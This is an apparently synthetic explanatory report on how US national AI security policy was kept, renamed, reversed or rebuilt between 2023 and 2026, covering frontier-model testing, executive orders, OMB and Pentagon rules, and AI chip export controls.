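# Political turnover and continuity in national AI security policy

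## What national AI security policy consists of

National AI security policy is what a government does about the risks that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses to national security and public safety. It includes testing AI models for dangerous abilities, controlling exports of AI chips and models, and setting rules for the government's own use of AI, both military and civilian. Few governments had an office for AI security before 2023. Since then, the United States, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Japan have all changed leaders, and each new government has had to decide which of its predecessor's AI policies to keep.

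### What the policy covers

Testing deals mostly with frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. The worry is that such a model could break into computer networks or help someone with modest training make a biological or chemical weapon. In pre-release testing, government staff or evaluators working for the government examine a model for these abilities before the developer releases it.

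An AI safety institute or AI security institute (governments use both names) usually does this work. It employs machine-learning researchers and specialists in cybersecurity and biology, tests models, develops better tests and publishes guidance. It is not normally a regulator and cannot order a company to hold a model back. Britain's AI Security Institute ("the UK institute" below) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models had completed a test simulating the computer network of a firm that produces sensitive commercial research, according to AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

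The American counterpart is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In this report, "the US testing centre" refers to the unit under all three names. The newest name fits a September 2026 order in which President Donald Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the term (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

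An evaluation at the centre starts when a company hands over a model, often before its public release. Companies frequently supply a version with reduced or no safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's abilities when it refuses requests. Specialists from other agencies may take part. The findings help officials understand what the model can do, and the company may use them to improve its product but is not required to. NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre had completed more than 40 such evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

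Besides addressing AI's dangers, the centre has the job of comparing American and foreign systems, looking for hidden backdoors in rivals' models, and opposing foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six teams, including ones for cyber, chemistry and biology, and the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). None was hiring when NIST updated the page on 30 September 2026.

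Export controls give a government some control over who can build frontier models, because training one takes large numbers of specialised chips and the government decides who may buy them. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, issues the export licences. Controls can also cover a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. A government may promote exports to friendly countries while restricting them elsewhere. For example, the US federal website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* advertises a programme, dating from July 2025, to export American chips, models and standards to allies.

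National AI security policy also covers the government's own use of AI. The 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law on defence policy, has provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press's *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On the civilian side, a July 2025 presidential order bars federal agencies from using models the administration regards as ideologically biased. The White House counts that order among its main AI measures in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), although the order has little to do with security.

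### What a new government can change

A new government can change the legal instruments, agencies, staff and advisers. How quickly it can do so varies widely.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it alone. Trump revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI on the day he took office in January 2025, according to a note to the US Code in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Changing a regulation usually takes months or years because the agency has to publish a proposal and take comments first, though export controls are largely exempt from that procedure. Repealing a statute is slower still, because only Congress can do it. The same chapter contains the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which has remained law through two changes of president. People who want an agency or a policy to outlast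 an election are usually advised to codify it, which means putting it into a statute.

Putting a policy into law protects it less from reversal in a parliamentary system such as Britain's or Canada's than in the United States, because a government with a majority there can usually pass the law it wants.

Agencies without a statute of their own are easy to remake. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI without a vote or comment period, by announcing the change in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. A president can add bodies just as easily. In October 2026 Trump created the "Super Intelligence Force", a team of four under Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal work on AI, according to ANI's *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026).

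The important distinction among staff is between political appointees, whom the government of the day chooses and who usually leave with it, and career officials, whom an agency hires on merit and who normally stay. Career officials can still resign, and their superiors can reassign them. Reporting lines can also change while the organisation chart stays the same. NIST describes the US testing centre as reporting directly to NIST's director, but two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

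Advisers change the fastest and are the hardest to trace. Some are special government employees, temporary officials who are expected to serve at most 130 days in any 365 and may keep outside work. If they have money in the industry, the rules call for them to stay out of the decision (recusal) or get written permission to take part (an ethics waiver). Other advisers have no official post. In May 2026 Trump put off signing an order on AI security, reportedly after calls from technology figures including David Sacks, an investor who had already left his job as the White House's "AI czar" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

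Because of episodes like this, arguments about AI policy often use two terms from the study of regulation. The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the companies those posts affect. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence causes policy to serve the industry instead of the public. People can move between these jobs without capture taking place, so such moves alone are not evidence of capture.

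### Kinds of turnover

Turnover can mean a new party in power, a new leader from the same party, or new officials under the same leader.

A change of governing party is the most visible kind of political turnover. The United States had one in January 2025, Britain in July 2024 and South Korea in June 2025. The incoming party has often campaigned against its predecessor's policy and has a reason to be seen undoing it. A new leader from the same party has less reason to undo the policy, having usually served in the government that made it or at least voted for it. Canada had this kind of change when Mark Carney succeeded Justin Trudeau in March 2025, as did Japan when Sanae Takaichi succeeded Shigeru Ishiba that October.

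Changes of officials under the same leader get the least attention, but in a small agency they may matter as much as an election. The US testing centre lost two directors in the spring and summer of 2026 under the same president. Collin Burns, who had worked at the AI company Anthropic, was out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

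Policy can also change for reasons other than turnover. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a remarkable shift afterwards among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. There had been no election, but some personnel had also changed around the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the shift was due to the model and how much to the change in personnel.

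### Reversed, renamed, kept or rebuilt

A reversal is a change that ends or contradicts what an earlier policy required, so that someone must now do something different or no longer has to do something. Changing only a policy's name or wording is not a reversal. By this definition, a policy can end up in one of four ways under a new government.

A new administration can reverse national AI security policy. Biden's order required AI companies to submit their safety test results to the government, and Trump dropped the requirement on his first day in office, as CIO Dive reported.

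The centre's written assignment hardly changed when it was renamed from CAISI to CAISSI. The six tasks that NIST now lists for it are almost word for word the six that the Commerce Department gave it in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

A new administration can keep a testing partnership, perhaps on new terms. The partnerships that Anthropic and OpenAI entered in 2024, under Biden, were still running in May 2026, although a spokesperson told Axios that they were now based on updated memoranda.

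A policy can also be rebuilt, when a government brings back something close to what it or a predecessor had scrapped. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order Trump signed in June 2026, again gives the government a way to see powerful models early, but only if the developer agrees. This is weaker than a duty to report, so the rebuilt policy does not fully restore the old one.

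Official statements about a change are a poor guide to which of the four it is. Lutnick's 2025 statement that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" sounded like a reversal, although the institute's standards had been voluntary and, as Axios noted, the centre went on testing models.

### Why the field changes so easily

One reason is that a three-year-old office has had little time to acquire the long-serving staff, court rulings and outside supporters that make an older agency awkward to abolish.

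Much of US AI security policy rests on executive action. Members of Congress have introduced plenty of AI bills, but the Future of Privacy Forum, in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, found limited movement towards enacting them. The US testing centre still had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to give it one (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Accounts differ on the centre's original basis. Axios credits Biden's 2023 order with establishing it, while NIST (2024) wrote only that its founding followed the order. NIST's looser wording fits the fact that the institute, as the centre was then known, continued to exist for months after Trump revoked the order.

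Much of the policy also depends on companies agreeing to it. Developers bring their models to the US testing centre voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the voluntary scheme of June 2026 could leave gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. That September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord that commits the companies to internal controls and outside audits. Trump described it as "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), and the text leaves open whether the steps should later become law.

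Revoking an executive order does not cancel a voluntary agreement between an agency and a company, and the 2024 partnerships outlived the order that preceded them. But a voluntary agreement provides no way to hold either party to it once that party loses interest.

### Timeline: United States, October 2023 to December 2026

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).
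- 29 August 2024: The AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- 20 January 2025: Trump takes office and revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs his own order on AI, Executive Order 14179, a date given in McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.
- June 2025: Lutnick turns the AI Safety Institute into CAISI.
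- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary government access to frontier models before release.
- 29 September 2026: Trump orders agencies to adopt the term "super intelligence" and signs the voluntary accord with AI companies.
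- 4 October 2026: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force, as covered in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).
- 24 November 2026: CAISSI publishes draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February 2027.

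## How executive orders and rules are revoked, replaced or kept

How hard it is for a new president to undo an AI policy depends first on the kind of document it is in. A signature is enough to undo some documents, while others require months of procedure or an act of Congress. The documents below are ordered from easiest to hardest to undo, though the easiest are not always undone first. For example, a Pentagon directive that any defence secretary could rewrite has lasted, in one version or another, through three changes of president.

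### What a president has to do

A president can revoke an executive order at any time, without giving a reason, just by signing another one. The law firm Linklaters (2026) reminded clients of this after Trump signed his June 2026 order on AI.

Courts seldom intervene. The manuscript *Between Two Fires* gives two reasons: few people can show standing (a personal stake that entitles them to sue), and the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on how agencies make rules, doesn't let courts review executive orders. Congress can overturn an order by statute, cut its funding or hold hearings.

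Changing an order also takes work inside the government. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, the political scientist Sharece Thrower describes orders as the product of long negotiation with agencies, not of a president writing alone. Revoking an order outright probably takes less work than rewriting it, because nobody has to agree on new text, but Thrower notes that researchers have yet to establish this.

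Guidance, contracts and regulations that agencies issued under an order also stay in force until someone withdraws them.

A presidential memorandum works almost the same way as an executive order. The main difference is that executive orders must appear in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, while a president can keep a memorandum out of it or classify part of the text. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to tell whether an old memorandum still has any effect.

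Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) takes longer to change. OMB, which works for the president, sends civilian agencies memoranda on how to carry out laws and orders. A president can tell OMB to change a memorandum, but its staff then have to write a new version and the agencies have to adjust their policies to it. In January 2025 Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise two of Biden's AI memoranda, and it took 70. OMB couldn't just withdraw them, because laws passed in 2020 and 2022 require it to give agencies guidance on AI. A department's internal directives are about as easy to change as these memoranda, since its leaders can reissue them without consulting the public.

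Regulations take much longer to revoke than executive orders. After the usual proposal and comment period, the agency has to answer the important comments and give reasons for its decision, and lawsuits follow. Courts can strike down a repeal if the agency explained it badly. In 2020 the Supreme Court stopped the first Trump administration from ending a programme for immigrants who had arrived as children, because officials had not properly explained the decision. The Obama administration had created that programme with a memorandum rather than a regulation, so even an informal policy can be hard to end once many people rely on it.

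A new administration has two quick ways to block its predecessor's rules. It can freeze rules that are unfinished. A rule that is still a proposal on inauguration day has almost no protection. If a rule was finished recently, Congress can pass a resolution cancelling it by simple majorities, which the president must then sign.

A statute is harder to undo than an executive order or a rule. Repeal takes both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, and ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of 100 votes. A president who dislikes a statute can still ask Congress for little money to carry it out, so a law can remain in force while agencies do little to implement it.

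### How long executive orders last

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) studies executive orders from 1937 to 2013 using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The data include one entry per order for each year it stays in force. The model estimates how political conditions at signing and in each later year affect the chance that a president revokes the order.

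Executive orders do not last as long when the sitting president is ideologically far from the one who signed them. They last longer if the signer faced a Congress controlled by the other party, if they are based on a recent statute, or if they concern foreign policy. Thrower argues that an opposing Congress has this effect because conflict between the branches leads to better-made orders with broader agreement behind them.

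Based on these findings, Biden's AI order of October 2023 had mixed prospects. Republicans held the House when he signed it, which should have helped it last. But the next president came from the other party and had campaigned against the order, and it lasted less than 15 months.

*Between Two Fires* covers amendments and revocations of 2,951 non-ceremonial orders from 1955 to 2013. The odds that an order is revoked in a given year are 86% lower when the other party controls Congress than when Congress is friendly to the president. When the share of the public that disapproves of the president rises from 28% to 46%, the odds fall by 83%. Because the average order had only a 1.1% chance of revocation in any year, these large relative drops are small in absolute terms. Neither condition made amendments significantly less likely, which suggests that a president who expects resistance may amend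 an order instead of revoking it. In January 2025, Trump had little reason to expect resistance from Congress, because Republicans controlled both chambers.

Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, corrected errors in Thrower's data, including 65 orders credited to the wrong revoking president, and got broadly similar results. But they found that adding or removing control variables could turn several of the main effects from positive to negative. The effect of disagreement between presidents was the most robust, so it is more reliable than the findings about Congress.

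Lowande and Poznansky extended the data to early 2021 and counted about 1,600 revocations among roughly 6,500 orders, which means presidents had not revoked about 75% of them. This total is a misleading measure of how durable executive orders are, for several reasons.

Many revocations are housekeeping. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan signed one order revoking more than 360 others, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. The White House called them "obsolete or inactive". The order got Reagan some good press for cutting red tape but changed almost nothing the government did. When Thrower left it out of the analysis, the main effects weakened.

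An order can also lapse in practice without anyone revoking it. In January 2009 President Barack Obama ordered the closure of the Guantánamo Bay prison within a year. The prison stayed open, and the order remained formally in force for years afterwards. A count based on revocations would list the order as surviving throughout that time.

The total also depends on what researchers count. *Between Two Fires*, which starts later and counts some replaced orders as revoked, reports that 33% were revoked.

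Conversely, an order's effects can remain after a president revokes it. In 2015, an Obama order recalled some military equipment from police forces, including armoured vehicles, and the Pentagon scrapped much of it. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the armoured vehicles didn't come back. Lowande and Poznansky argue that presidents have less reason to revoke orders with effects like this, which move or use up government property or assign staff to a task. Presidents revoked 21% of these orders, compared with 30% of others. The gap remains after controlling for political conditions, though it is a correlation.

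*Persistent Unilateral Action* describes another way an order can have a lasting effect. In its formal model, an order can strengthen a weak interest group, and that strength later reduces opposition to what the group wants. It is hard to think of a group that Biden's AI order strengthened in this way during its 15 months. A reporting requirement is also among the easiest policies to undo, because companies can stop reporting the day after it ends.

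### What happened to the main AI instruments

| Instrument | Outcome in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order on AI (October 2023) | Trump revoked it on 20 January | Still revoked |
| The order's reporting duties for developers | Ended with the order | No compulsory replacement; the June 2026 scheme is voluntary |
| National security memorandum on AI (October 2024) | Stayed in force | Trump rescinded and replaced it on 5 June 2026 |
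| OMB's memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI (2024) | OMB replaced both on 3 April | The replacement on AI use was still current in June 2026 |
| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons (2012, revised 2023) | Unchanged | Trump ordered an update by early September 2026; no public confirmation that it came out |
| Trump's first-term orders on AI (2019 and 2020) | In force, Biden having kept both | A 2022 statute also requires the lists of AI uses that the 2020 order introduced |

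Accounts of this record differ widely. Klare (2026) writes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that Trump's January 2025 order required officials to end all of Biden's measures regulating advanced models. Others think little changed except the wording. Each account fits some of the rows.

### Biden's order and the reporting duties

The clearest reversal was the end of companies' duty to report on very large AI models. Biden's order had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence, to make companies report to the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do something dangerous.

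In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have turned these duties into quarterly reports, but it didn't finish the rule before Biden left office. If it had, Trump's officials would have needed to repeal the rule separately. Instead, Trump ended the duties on his first day by revoking Biden's order, one of 78 orders and memoranda he revoked that day.

In his replacement order of 23 January 2025, Trump told White House advisers to review every action agencies had taken under Biden's order and identify any that conflicted with a new policy of maintaining American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so. The order was narrower than Klare's description, because actions that didn't conflict with the new policy could stay. It also gave the advisers a lot of room to decide what counted as a conflict.

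### The budget office's rules, clause by clause

The review's practical effect is clearest in OMB's guidance on agencies' use of AI. Biden's OMB issued memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024, and Trump's OMB replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025.

| Subject | Biden's memorandum (2024) | Trump's memorandum (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Each agency appoints a chief AI officer | Kept |
| Oversight | Large agencies set up a senior AI board | Kept |
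| Openness | Agencies list their AI uses every year | Kept |
| Uses that need extra care | Two categories, for effects on safety and on rights | One "high-impact" category |
| Checks before use | Testing and an impact assessment | Kept |
| Discrimination | Agencies look for unfair differences between groups and reduce them | Dropped as a separate duty |
| People whom a decision harms | Notice, human review and, where practicable, a way to opt out | Human review and appeal kept; notice and opt-out dropped |
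| Exceptions | The chief AI officer can waive the checks | Kept |
| Deadline for the checks | December 2024 | April 2026 |

Most of the structure is the same, including the job titles, though someone who read only the press statements from either administration would probably not expect this. But the memorandum did reverse two policies. People refused a benefit with the help of an AI system lost the right under this guidance to be told about it, and agencies no longer had a specific duty to look for discrimination. The memorandum also gave agencies another 16 months to put the checks in place.

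OMB replaced its memorandum on buying AI on the same day. M-25-21 was still the current guidance in June 2026, when Trump's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026) directed officials to keep the rules for national security systems as close to that guidance as appropriate.

Some of what OMB kept had begun in Trump's first administration, which made it easier to keep. His 2019 order set priorities for AI research, standards and training. His 2020 order gave civilian agencies principles for using AI and required them to list their uses of it. Biden revoked neither order. Congress made the lists a legal requirement in 2022, and Biden's 2023 order built on the 2020 order by requiring agencies to appoint chief AI officers.

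### The security memorandum

Biden's order also called for a memorandum on AI in national security, which he signed on 24 October 2024. It ran to nearly 40 pages, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The following January, Shaw (2025) pointed out in *The National Security Memo on AI* that Trump could rescind it on his first day. Trump revoked Biden's order but left the memorandum in force for more than 16 months. It is hard to know from outside how closely agencies followed it during that time.

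On 5 June 2026 Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance and replaced them with a new memorandum, NSPM-11. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justified the change by saying that Biden's version had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors.

In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon under Biden, found "more continuity than change" between the Biden and Trump memoranda once the rhetoric was set aside. Both memoranda hold commanders and agency heads responsible for how they use AI. Trump's also requires testing, and it forbids using AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech.

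In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center took the opposite view, accusing the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

Judging by the text, I think Horowitz is right about the general principles, but several specific rules changed. Biden's companion framework, which listed uses of AI that agencies must avoid, such as taking humans out of decisions to use nuclear weapons, is also gone. In the same article, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, also points out that Biden's policy sent the testing of frontier models through NIST, while Trump's has the security agencies build their own testing.

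The memorandum also places new demands on companies. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off or materially alter a system the military depends on without government approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz both connect these clauses to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance.

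In June, it was too early to judge continuity firmly because Trump had left much of the detail to later documents, including a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both due within 90 days. Some of Biden's limits may have returned in the annex, which the public can't see.

### The autonomous weapons directive

The Obama administration issued Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. It stayed in force through Trump's first term, and Biden's Pentagon revised it in January 2023, saying that "the core of the directive remains unchanged" (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

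According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. It requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need". A weapon must be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates.

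Congress hasn't put the directive into law, so a defence secretary can still rewrite it. But a 2023 statute requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change and explain it. Later laws require yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice of any waiver.

NSPM-11 gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days, until early September 2026, to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. This is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Horowitz thought an update made sense given how fast the technology was changing. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) was more worried and asked Hegseth in a letter what the department would do about the risks if a rapid update shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

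On 23 September, almost three weeks after the deadline, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the senior review as a current requirement. Wood and Hamilton doubt that rewriting the rules can speed things up as much as people hope. Retraining a model can change its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace, and testing one version may take longer than building the next. A separate legal review of whether a weapon could be used lawfully has been Pentagon policy since 1974 and comes under a different directive.

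Practice can also change while the text of a policy stays the same. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That instruction didn't amend the weapons directive, but it pressured companies to loosen limits they had written into their own contracts.

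### Everything reversed, or only the wording?

Some federal AI policies ended under Trump, and others survived. Trump ended the main federal duty on companies to report on their most powerful models, and nothing compulsory has replaced it. OMB removed specific protections for people affected by the government's own AI. But agencies still have chief AI officers, yearly lists of their AI uses and checks before high-impact uses, and the weapons directive did not change in 2025.

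The rule that Trump dropped at once applied to private companies, while most of what he kept or rewrote applied to the government. This fits his administration's aims of freeing AI developers from regulation and getting agencies to use more AI, since agencies need some rules before they can buy and use it with confidence. But these are only a handful of cases, and the 2026 contract demands show that the administration was willing to put new burdens on companies when the military was the customer.

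The date of the count also matters. A count in December 2025 would have included the security memorandum among the policies still in place, but it was gone six months later.

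## Controls on AI chip exports under Biden and Trump

Export controls also bind private companies, but Trump did not drop them when he took office. The ban on selling China the best American chips has lasted from October 2022 to December 2026. Nearly every other part of the controls has changed, some more than once, and most of the changes came without a change of government.

### How an export control works

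The Bureau of Industry and Security's main performance measure for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Exporters need a licence to ship chips with a TPP above a set threshold to certain countries.

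Chips that need an export licence can still be sold abroad if officials approve the application. Officials refuse almost all applications under a "presumption of denial", but consider each one individually under case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security can therefore allow or block sales to a country by changing how it reviews applications, without changing the threshold above which chips need a licence.

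Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security can change export controls by issuing a final rule without proposing it first. It can act even faster by writing to a company to say that a particular product now needs a licence. In August 2022, such a letter stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China six weeks before the bureau published a rule.

### From China to the whole world

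The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to send China any chip with a performance score of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had explained the thinking three weeks earlier, saying that the United States used to be content with staying a couple of generations ahead but now needed as large a lead as possible.

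Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links to other chips but nearly the same computing power for AI. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the rule to cover such chips. From 17 November 2023, any chip with a performance score of at least 4,800 needed a licence, whatever the speed of its links. Smaller chips also needed one if their performance per square millimetre was high enough. The requirement was extended to deliveries abroad, in Malaysia for example, if the buyer had its headquarters in China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 where a lower tier of the controls began.

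In its last week, the Biden administration extended the controls worldwide. Its January 2025 "diffusion" rule let 18 close allies buy chips freely, set quotas for most other countries, and kept China barred. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Alan Estevez, who then ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, described the aim in a bureau release as "the responsible diffusion of frontier AI technology across the world". Nvidia publicly attacked the rule before it was released.

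### One rule withdrawn, one chip stopped and released

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* that it would not enforce the rule. The department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, and it promised a replacement.

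No replacement rule came for 18 months, and the old rule was neither enforced nor formally repealed. This left companies unsure which earlier requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies may have used the confusion to obtain advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. At the end of May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance stating that the 2023 requirement for such subsidiaries had been in force all along.

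Meanwhile, the same officials had tightened the controls on China. Members of Congress had been calling for tighter limits since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export its H20 chips to China, citing the risk that they would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion as a result.

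The halt lasted about three months. In mid-July, after chief executive Jensen Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down. Beijing then discouraged Chinese firms from buying the H20, so the arrangement produced little revenue.

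In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened controls again by extending its blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. In November the bureau suspended the rule for a year, after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in which China held back new limits on rare earths (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with 25% going to the US government, according to JD Supra. This was a much bigger concession than the H20. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*, a critical forum post, describes the H200 as six times as powerful as the H20.

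The terms are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, an exporter has to meet several conditions:

- The sales must not delay orders from American customers.
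- Shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer has to screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment, in the United States.

The presumption of denial still applies to anything more powerful, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

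The testing condition also helps the government collect its 25%. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 act forbids charging for licence applications. But the chips come from Taiwan, and requiring them to pass through the United States for testing allows the government to charge a tariff when they enter. Trump imposed a 25% tariff in January 2026. The 15% arrangement for the H20 was not based on a published rule.

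The bureau approved licences to export more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, had pressured staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections.

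Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The Chinese government also required import licences. It let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of what each company had American permission to buy had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping to China, after sales of $2.4 billion in its latest quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Because Beijing was also holding back the trade, it is hard to judge from the low numbers how well the American safeguards work.

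### Smuggling, a new rule and a hearing

The main worry in late 2026 is chips that reach China without a licence or that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Much of the attention is on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China.

*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes how the 2023 rule blocking sales to Chinese-headquartered firms worldwide did not prevent sales to Megaspeed. Three weeks after the government imposed the rule, Megaspeed's ownership moved to a newly formed Singapore entity, and four days later Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Suppliers needed no licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, yet it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. McGuire calls this, at a minimum, a massive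 compliance failure inside Nvidia.

On 16 November 2026 the government responded with a rule on remote access. Suppliers now need a licence for any data centre worldwide that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, equal to about 760 H200s (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though American companies operating there are exempt if they file monthly reports. Unusually, the bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

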